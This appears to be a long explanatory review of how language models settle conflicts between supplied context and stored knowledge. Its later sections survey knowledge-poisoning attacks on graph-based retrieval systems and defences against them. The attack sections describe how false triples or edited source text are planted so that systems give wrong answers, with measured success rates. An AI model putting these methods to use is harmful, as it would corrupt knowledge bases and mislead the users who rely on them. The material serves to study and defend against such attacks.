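Without the triple, Denmark would have a probability of 98%. With the false triple, recall still puts Denmark four points ahead, but copying adds five to Sweden. With the true triple, copying would add those five points to Denmark instead, and Denmark would win by 11 to 2.

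Recall and copying overlap in real models. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that passes a country's name to the final position but can also turn it into the capital's name. Later layers also process what earlier layers have added, so changing one contribution can change others.

### Switching off copying and recall

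Early studies looked for the attention heads responsible for each side of this competition. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave small open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, they found one that consistently favoured the true capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of answers naming the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share naming the true one fell from 43% to 4%.

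A negative multiplier reverses a head's contribution, so this result doesn't measure how much the head normally adds. The head mostly promoted geographical words and did not control memory in general. On a dataset with many other kinds of fact, the same change reduced both true and false answers and produced more unrelated ones.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, processes a question about a capital when the prompt gives a false answer. The final token first received information about the relation and the subject of the question. In later layers it received the possible answers, with some attention heads supplying the remembered capital and others the one in the prompt. When the model was answering from memory, blocking its attention to the false capital made the true one more likely.

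Jin and colleagues then set the output of selected heads to zero in eight models. Removing heads that favoured the context raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% on average. Removing heads that favoured memory raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. They chose the heads using one-sentence statements, which resemble serialised triples, but removing the same heads also worked on longer passages. The effect was weaker on other relations. In GPT-2 XL, answers from memory rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals and from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages. They did not measure whether removing the heads damaged the models' other abilities.

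When the prompt stated both the true and the false capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time. It seemed to copy that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. In the invented example, copying would add five points to both countries, and Denmark would win 11 to 7. This may help explain why a false edge in GRACE did much less damage when the correct edge was also present.

Memory can also win because some attention heads work against copying from the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 model completed 96% of 10,000 such prompts with the false answer. Attention contributed more to the false answer's lead than the feed-forward layers did. Two heads accounted for about 70% of the effect against the false answer, mainly by attending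 to the false word and lowering its score. Lowering that score can let the remembered answer win even if its own score doesn't rise.

Removing these two heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share to about 50%. But the word "Redefine" arguably tells the model to accept the false statement, so the original 96% share of false answers is not an error rate.

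### Heads that change roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed that the division into memory heads and context heads was too simple. They gave Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, either a single false sentence or a paragraph of persuasive false evidence. They then took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer in the one-sentence test. For two of these heads, removal lowered that probability when the model was given the paragraph. Removing one of the two raised the probability by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

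Removing more heads did not always make the true answer more likely. With the false paragraph, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing one head raised this to 0.12 and removing three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Later heads depend on the output of earlier ones, so a removal that helps alone may not help in combination with others.

Their method, JuICE, therefore runs the model twice. It records the outputs of selected heads in the first run and adds scaled copies of those outputs in the second. It selects only heads that have the desired effect, or at least not the opposite effect, on every type of conflict tested. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also concludes from this work that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either memory or context.

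### Steering along one direction

Researchers can also change the hidden state directly. A hidden state is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and adding a fixed vector moves that point in one direction. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes a single dimension that influences whether a model follows the context or its prior knowledge. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), the 2024 paper found this dimension in one layer after fine-tuning models to choose between the two sources.

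Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, computed such a direction without fine-tuning. They gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of France?", once alone and once after a false statement that the capital is Lyon. They used questions that the model reliably answered correctly alone but wrongly after the false statement. They then averaged the hidden states of the final token for each kind of prompt, at a layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, and subtracted one from the other:

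v = average without context − average with false context

To steer a new answer, they added a multiple of this vector to the final token's hidden state at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards memory, and a negative α pushes it towards the context. The table shows results on NQ-Swap, which uses Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names. Each pair of figures gives the share of answers that came from the desired source before and after steering.

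| Model | Steered towards memory | Steered towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Directions from a random split, used as a control, changed these rates by less than two points. This direction can therefore cause a model to change its source, but the experiment doesn't show that an unmodified model uses the same direction to choose. Several other interventions gave similar gains.

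More contextual evidence made memory harder to recover. When Lou and colleagues increased the evidence from one unit to eight, Llama's share of answers from memory fell from 33.7% to 17.1%. Steering raised the share to 56.8% with one unit but only 47.9% with eight. This fits the account of competing scores, in which repeated evidence adds to the score of the answer copied from the context.

Yu and colleagues found it harder to promote the remembered answer than the one in the prompt, and *To Copy or Not to Copy* likewise concludes that copying is easier to induce than recall. But in Lou and colleagues' results, Llama and Gemma moved further towards memory than towards context. Whether it is easier to push a model towards memory or context seems to depend on the model and the method.

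A direction learned from these simple conflicts also helped models use retrieved documents, earlier conversations and explicit rules. But steering, like AdaCAD, doesn't check which source is right.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states reveal the source of an answer. They trained a simple classifier on Llama 3 models' answers to factual questions, then tested it on computer code. Its accuracy was mostly close to 50%, which is what guessing would give, but reached 80.65% in some later layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. A signal of the conflict carries over somewhat between tasks, at least in the largest of the three models.

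The code experiments also show that context doesn't always outweigh memory. When the prompt stated that a function in the models' earlier solution was deprecated, the models usually kept using it. Bae and colleagues also found that the words that received the most attention did not always match the source of the answer, so attention alone is an uncertain guide to what the model used.

### Errors when the subgraph is correct

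A language model can also answer incorrectly when given correct triples, as Llama 2 7B sometimes did on the one-hop film questions in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*. Li and colleagues compared 5,000 of its answers with two measures of the model's internal activity. The answer path here is the set of shortest paths to the right answers.

The first measure, structural shortcut reliance, compares attention to the answer path with attention to everything else:

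shortcut reliance = average of (attention to the answer path − attention to the rest)

The average covers all layers, heads and answer tokens, and can range from −1 to 1. The second measure, semantic alignment, compares each answer token's hidden state near the end of the model with embeddings of the triples on and around the answer path. It takes the highest similarity for each token and averages these values over the answer.

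Li and colleagues split the answers at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Attention | Alignment with the evidence | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | High | 5.0% |
| Concentrated on the path | High | 9.5% |
| Concentrated on the path | Low | 10.9% |
| Broad | Low | 22.2% |

Even in the groups with broad attention, about 85% of attention went to the path, compared with about 88% in the concentrated groups. These figures rest on the formula's assumption that all attention goes either to the path or to the rest. For a one-hop question, the path triple contains the answer, so attending to it is not obviously a bad shortcut.

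Broad attention was associated with fewer errors when alignment was high and more when it was low. On two-hop questions, however, concentrated attention was associated with more errors at both levels of alignment. When alignment was low, for instance, the error rate was 54.4% with concentrated attention and 18.4% with broad attention. Alignment was the more consistent signal, since the group with the highest average alignment had the fewest errors on both sets.

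Neither measure alone is a good predictor of whether an answer is wrong. The correlations with the label for correct or wrong answers were −0.05 for shortcut reliance and 0.15 for alignment, or about 0.3% and 2% of the variation. The differences were statistically significant, but with 5,000 answers even small differences can be.

A classifier using both measures did much better than either measure alone. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, was 0.83. The individual measures scored 0.55 and 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. However, both measures as defined start from the path to the correct answer. A working system doesn't know that path, so it would need a substitute to use the classifier.

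Li and colleagues interpret low alignment as a sign that the feed-forward layers failed to use the evidence and the model then fell back on memory. But the hidden state they measured also contains the output of attention. Low alignment could also result from the error, because an answer that isn't in the triples will tend to resemble them less. They acknowledge that the analysis is observational and that changing the internal signals would be a better test.

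Llama 2 dates from 2023, but newer Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed the same overall differences between right and wrong answers. Jeripity Venkata also cites a 2025 study that gives some causal support for the general idea. In that study, errors arose both when attention heads failed to retain the context and when feed-forward layers overwrote it with stored knowledge.

### How training shifts the balance

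Training determines how strongly a model copies from its context and how strongly it recalls stored knowledge. A model learns by predicting the next word, which it can do from stored knowledge or from the preceding text. If the text already reveals the answer, training does less to make the model store it. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* that training with a lot of relevant context can therefore make a model depend on context.

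Part of their argument is a simple proof. Let I(k) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep errors below a given level when the model sees k tokens of text. If a longer text of m tokens includes the shorter one, then

I(m) ≤ I(k)

A model given the longer text can ignore the extra part, so it never needs to store more than a model given the shorter text. The proof shows that context can replace stored knowledge, but not that ordinary training will produce a model that uses context this way.

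To test that, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them were from the question's field. They then tested the models on new questions with supporting documents, misleading documents or no documents.

Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents were misleading or absent. Every version had eight documents, so the number of documents can't explain the difference. A reader fine-tuned only on correct subgraphs may learn the same reliance on context, because its training data contains no triples that it should reject.

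Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained one part of the model at a time, using three of the smaller Qwen3 models and eight relevant documents per question. Training only the attention parts gave better results with supporting documents but made the models more vulnerable to misleading ones. Training only the feed-forward layers gave better results without documents and reduced the damage from misleading ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the two parts have different roles, because the researchers chose which part to change.

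Researchers trained very small models on artificial tasks with worked examples in the prompt, then tested them with examples that followed a wrong rule. On simple bit and string operations, models trained with more examples became more likely to follow the wrong rule. This did not happen for arithmetic modulo 10, and it happened for a letter-shifting cipher only with the longest prompts. The researchers suggest that models come to depend on the examples when using them is easier than learning the rule.

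Longer training texts had a related effect in models trained from scratch on books. Closed-book accuracy was highest when the models were trained on about 2,048 tokens at a time and declined with longer texts. These models had at most 750 million parameters, and the experiment did not test false context, so it is only indirect evidence about how large models handle a false triple.

Context is less likely to outweigh memory when a fact is repeated often in training. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country appeared in Pythia's training data. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave its true capital despite a false statement in the prompt. As model size increased, models also gave the true capital more often, first for frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones.

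Instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, can make the model rely more on supplied text or more on its memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) argues that it can weaken the use of supplied text, because many training examples don't depend on any. The paper proposes marking the examples that do, so that the model learns when to pay more attention to the text. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) reports that including supporting text during instruction tuning makes answers follow the supplied text more closely.

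The facts used in training also affect how far a model relies on its context. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which draws on earlier experiments, training a model on answers it can already give from memory makes it rely more on memory. Training it on examples in which the context contradicts its memory makes it rely more on the context, as Longpre and colleagues also found.

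Such training can go too far. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on questions that began with a false premise. The model quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise, but it never became good at questions where the premise was irrelevant, although these were just as common in the training data.

Other abilities may suffer too. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on supplied text. The model's answers became more faithful to the text, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers caused some of the fall, but the score also dropped considerably when the paper compared answers of similar length.

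## What happens when someone corrupts the graph on purpose

GRACE planted wrong edges to test how readers react. An attacker can do the same to make a system give wrong answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this knowledge poisoning, which it defines as inserting malicious content into a corpus, file, graph or memory before retrieval. The attacker doesn't change the model or the user's question, and the false material can affect every later question that retrieves it.

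A poisoned fact has to meet two conditions. The retriever must select it, and the reader must believe it. If we ignore wrong answers that the model would have given anyway,

p(false answer) = p(false fact retrieved) × p(reader adopts it | false fact retrieved)

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG Safety* that the systems they examined retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved a planted triple.

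### False triples in a curated graph

Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the graph and add up to 20 triples per question, but can't change or delete existing ones. The attacker knows the question but not its right answer, and can't see the retriever, the prompt or the output. As a control, they added the same number of randomly corrupted triples. The table shows F1 on WebQSP.

| System | Clean graph | Random false triples | Planted false triples |
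|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| G-Retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |

Random triples did little harm, so the damage came from the content of the planted triples, not their number. RoG mostly gave false answers alongside right ones. It still found 63.9% of the right answers, down from 76.1%, but only 34.2% of its answers were right, down from 74.0%. The attacker also had the language model published with RoG, which may be one reason the attack harmed RoG most.

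When Zhao and colleagues gave RoG's retrieved paths to six different readers, poisoning made each lose between 36% and 46% of its F1, with no clear trend from weak models to strong ones. The stronger models lost more points mainly because they started with higher scores. The paper nevertheless reports that models better at reasoning over graphs are more sensitive to poisoning.

The assumed access is realistic for a public graph such as Wikidata, which anyone can edit. The experiment was easier than a real attack, though, because there were no editors to notice and remove the new triples. In a private graph, the attacker would need an account with write permission.

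Accounts that can change the graph may be common. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a working graph of 42 million nodes that describes a company's code and answers queries from AI agents. The agents' tools shared one database connection without separate permissions for each user, so anyone logged in could change the graph. In one test, the graph showed a security check that did not exist in the code. An agent that had previously been unable to confirm any such check then concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

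Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted false data in all 269 valid trials with directed questions. With open-ended questions, the acceptance rate was between 3% and 55%. GPT-5.1 never accepted the data when the researchers pasted it into the prompt, but always accepted it when it came through a tool. Experiments that paste triples into a prompt may therefore understate the risk for some models.

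### Poisoning the text behind the graph

An attacker who can't write to the graph may still be able to add documents to the collection it is built from. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can only add documents and can't see the existing ones or the graph. They wrote about 300 multi-hop questions for each of four subjects and used them to compare PoisonedRAG, an attack designed for plain text retrieval, with their own attack, GRAGPoison. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

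| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain retrieval | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | PoisonedRAG on LightRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% | 81.1% | 76.8% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% | 98.2% | 94.7% |

Building a graph weakens the PoisonedRAG attack in two ways. First, the model that extracts the triples may leave out the false statement, or may write an accurate description when it reads true and false material together. Second, GraphRAG's search favours well-connected entities, and a newly planted entity has few connections.

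GRAGPoison instead exploits relations that many questions share. In the Sydney graph, every question that asks for the native country of someone born in Copenhagen relies on (Copenhagen, country, Denmark), so one false replacement could make all the answers wrong. In the experiments, each planted text affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. The advantage disappears when the questions have no facts in common. The GRAGPoison figures in the table come from tests in which the attacker knew which part of the graph each question relied on. This knowledge generally made the attack more successful.

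The follow-up, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, assumed that the attacker plants text on public web pages that the system may collect, and can ask the system questions. Their attack, also called KEPo, connects false material more closely to the existing graph. These are average success rates over three question sets:

| System | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 79.8% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
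| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 73.1% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 33.1% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 67.0% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 52.1% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 62.8% |

All three attacks did best against plain retrieval. Global search was the hardest to mislead because it ranks whole communities, and a little false text barely changes how relevant a community looks. GRAGPoison's averages are far below the rates that Liang and colleagues reported, but most of the gap seems to come from differences in the questions tested. On MuSiQue, which both teams used, GRAGPoison succeeded 80.2% of the time with GraphRAG's local search.

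A system that collects text from the open web is exposed to this kind of attack. A joke about putting glue on pizza reached Google's AI Overviews even though nobody was trying to plant it there. A closed collection is safer but still exposed, because people add documents to it.

### A test on building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, compared two attacks by someone who can add documents to a collection of UK building rules. One was a text attack modelled on PoisonedRAG, and the other was a graph attack adapted from GRAGPoison. One of the thesis's preregistered predictions was that the graph attack would succeed more often. Instead, the text attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and the graph attack on 22, though the difference was not significant after correction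 for multiple tests.

These rates are much lower than those of Liang and colleagues, partly because the thesis counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the false value and omitted the true one, whereas Liang and colleagues' main tests counted any wrong answer. The true value was missing from about 60% of answers under the text attack and about half under the graph attack.

The strict definition can also miss harm. In a smaller test of three rules, all 18 answers presented a false value as the current requirement. None counted as a success, because the answers also mentioned the true value.

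The thesis shows that a system can retrieve a planted passage without repeating its false value in the answer. With one planted passage per question, LightRAG cited that passage in all 225 answers in each half of the test, but the false value replaced the true one in only 16% of the answers in one half and 11% in the other.

### Sixty changed words

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, assumed that an attacker can't add documents but can edit a few words in a trusted one. They changed 60 of the 134,072 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, or 0.045%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, a cruder attack, lowered accuracy only to 85% in both systems.

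The edits fragmented the graph, much as accidental duplicates of Jørn Utzon would break the path to Copenhagen. In GraphRAG, only 28% of the original edges survived, although the total number of edges hardly changed. Some of this loss may be ordinary variation, since a language model can extract different triples from the same text on different runs. Wen and colleagues did not measure that variation. They used only 20 to 30 questions per document, so the fall in accuracy amounts to roughly 9 to 14 answers.

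Editing Wikipedia is easy, but the changes have to survive until the system copies the page. A second version of the attack, which targeted particular answers, succeeded up to 93.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues state that their attacker can't see the constructed graph, but this version uses information about its structure. Chen and colleagues left Wen's study out of their comparison because they think its attack requires full access to the database.

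### Provenance and write permissions

The most direct defence is to control who can add or change facts. In tests, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues removed the direct route of attack by making the graph read-only for the agents' tools. An attacker could still compromise the process that feeds data into the graph, so this process needs protection too.

When a system must accept contributions from outsiders, it can check provenance, the record of where each piece of material came from. He's thesis tested a filter that compares each passage's source with a list of approved files. It also tested checks on the triples and on the finished answer. The table shows results under the graph attack for 72 poisoned questions and 78 others.

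| Defence | Attack succeeded | Refused, poisoned questions | Right answers, poisoned questions | Right answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Triples checked against official values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer checked against cited evidence | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The provenance filter doubled accuracy on the poisoned questions without making the system refuse any. But it checks only where a passage came from, so it would miss a false statement in an approved file, including the kind of edit Wen and colleagues studied if someone made it before approval. Its settings also matter, since a variant that used a different graph search lost 32 points of accuracy on a clean index.

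The filter can also let false claims through, because LightRAG gives the reader descriptions of entities and relations as well as passages, and these descriptions don't record which document they came from. In the two remaining successful attacks that the thesis examined closely, the false claim reached the reader through these descriptions.

The content of a genuine amendment to the rules reached the reader by the same route, even though the filter had blocked its passages. When the amendment was in the collection but not on the approved list, the system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 3 of 20 without the amendment. A graph built from text therefore needs a recorded source for every description and triple, as well as for every passage.

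Scoring sources by trustworthiness is a weaker version of this defence. Liang and colleagues gave clean text a trust score of 5 out of 5 and suspicious text a score of 3, which cut GRAGPoison's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. A real system would identify suspicious text less reliably.

### Checks while the system builds the graph

A system can also screen text before extracting triples from it. One common method measures perplexity, or how unlikely the wording is according to a language model, since machine-written text may stand out. In tests by Liang and colleagues, this method did little better than guessing on text written by GPT-4o (AUC 0.53). For text written by Llama 3.1 8B, catching 80% of the poisoned passages required wrongly flagging 60% of the clean ones. Wen and colleagues also tested a language model as a detector, which caught at most 12% of the altered passages.

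These methods look for unusual writing, so they can miss false statements written in ordinary prose. Judging whether a triple is plausible may penalize true statements, since DEG-RAG gave low scores to unfamiliar facts that could well be true. Other proposals that the thesis reviews use date and confidence to settle conflicts between relations before adding them to the graph, but a recent relation can still be false.

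### A guard between the retriever and the reader

A system can check the retrieved subgraph before passing it to the reader. In the thesis, checking triples against a table of official values made no measurable difference, because the planted claims contradicted none of those values.

*Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) presents HoG-GRAG, a guard that checks whether the subgraph leads to one consistent answer. It splits the question into steps, uses a small language model to answer each step from the subgraph, and raises a flag if a step has no answer or more than one. To repair the subgraph, it looks for missing evidence in the full graph, goes back to earlier choices if necessary, and passes on only the triples that support a complete chain.

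For the Sydney question, the steps would be to find the architect, the birthplace and the country. If the subgraph placed Copenhagen in both Denmark and Norway, the guard would flag the last step. It would then choose the country whose evidence overlaps most with the evidence for the earlier steps. This may not identify the correct country, since both triples start from Copenhagen and no later step can rule one out.

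The test used 300 poisoned questions from each of two sets. The systems had answered all of them correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

| System and questions | Poisoned questions flagged | Flagged questions then answered correctly | Clean questions flagged | Extra model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 82.7% | 72.6% | 7.7% | 3.5 |
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 79.7% | 84.5% | 6.3% | 3.1 |
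| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 77.3% | 69.8% | 9.3% | 4.0 |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 70.7% | 61.3% | 8.0% | 3.5 |

The second column of percentages must be the share of flagged poisoned questions that the guard recovered, although Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues describe it as the share of all poisoned questions. For GraphRAG on HotpotQA, it is higher than the share flagged, which would be impossible otherwise because questions without a flag stay wrong. The guard therefore recovered between 43% and 67% of all poisoned questions. It did little harm to clean questions, at least 97.7% of which still had correct answers.

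The test conditions favoured the guard. All the questions had two hops, and the researchers supplied the steps instead of having the system work them out. The guard also treats several answers to one step as suspicious, so it might flag many WebQSP questions, which often have more than one correct answer. It is designed for attackers who add false edges but leave the true ones in place. An attacker who can edit the source text or delete triples may remove the evidence the repair needs.

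Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the guard and adapt to it. The thesis tested such attackers against its own defences, and they gained nothing. But the provenance filter had removed every planted passage from the context, so the result is little evidence of how well the other two defences work. A later test against the answer check alone also found no significant gain, though it could have missed a modest one.

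### Relying on the reader

The last chance to stop a false fact is when the reader writes the answer or just afterwards. The thesis's answer check compares each sentence with the evidence it cites and withholds the answer if the evidence doesn't clearly support it. The check kept the success rate of attacks low mainly by refusing to answer, and it ruined accuracy on clean questions. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean questions.

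The language model's own knowledge helps little against these attacks, as GRACE also found. When Liang and colleagues let GraphRAG use that knowledge, GRAGPoison's success rate fell by only 0.9 to 5.8 points. On the questions that Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues had selected because the attack worked, it still worked at least 96% of the time. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that stronger warnings in the system prompt had no effect. Letting agents compare the graph with other data sources cut acceptance of false data from 100% to between 0% and 25%.

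Canedo argues that the process for adding facts to a knowledge base should be protected as carefully as the prompt, because models don't notice when a subgraph is wrong. The poisoning studies are better evidence for this advice because they test deliberate corruption, whereas Canedo's wrong subgraphs came from unrelated questions.

Users can't rely on the model's tone as a warning either. In the thesis, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points on the questions the system answered, but it lowered the share of firmly worded answers by only 4.3 points.
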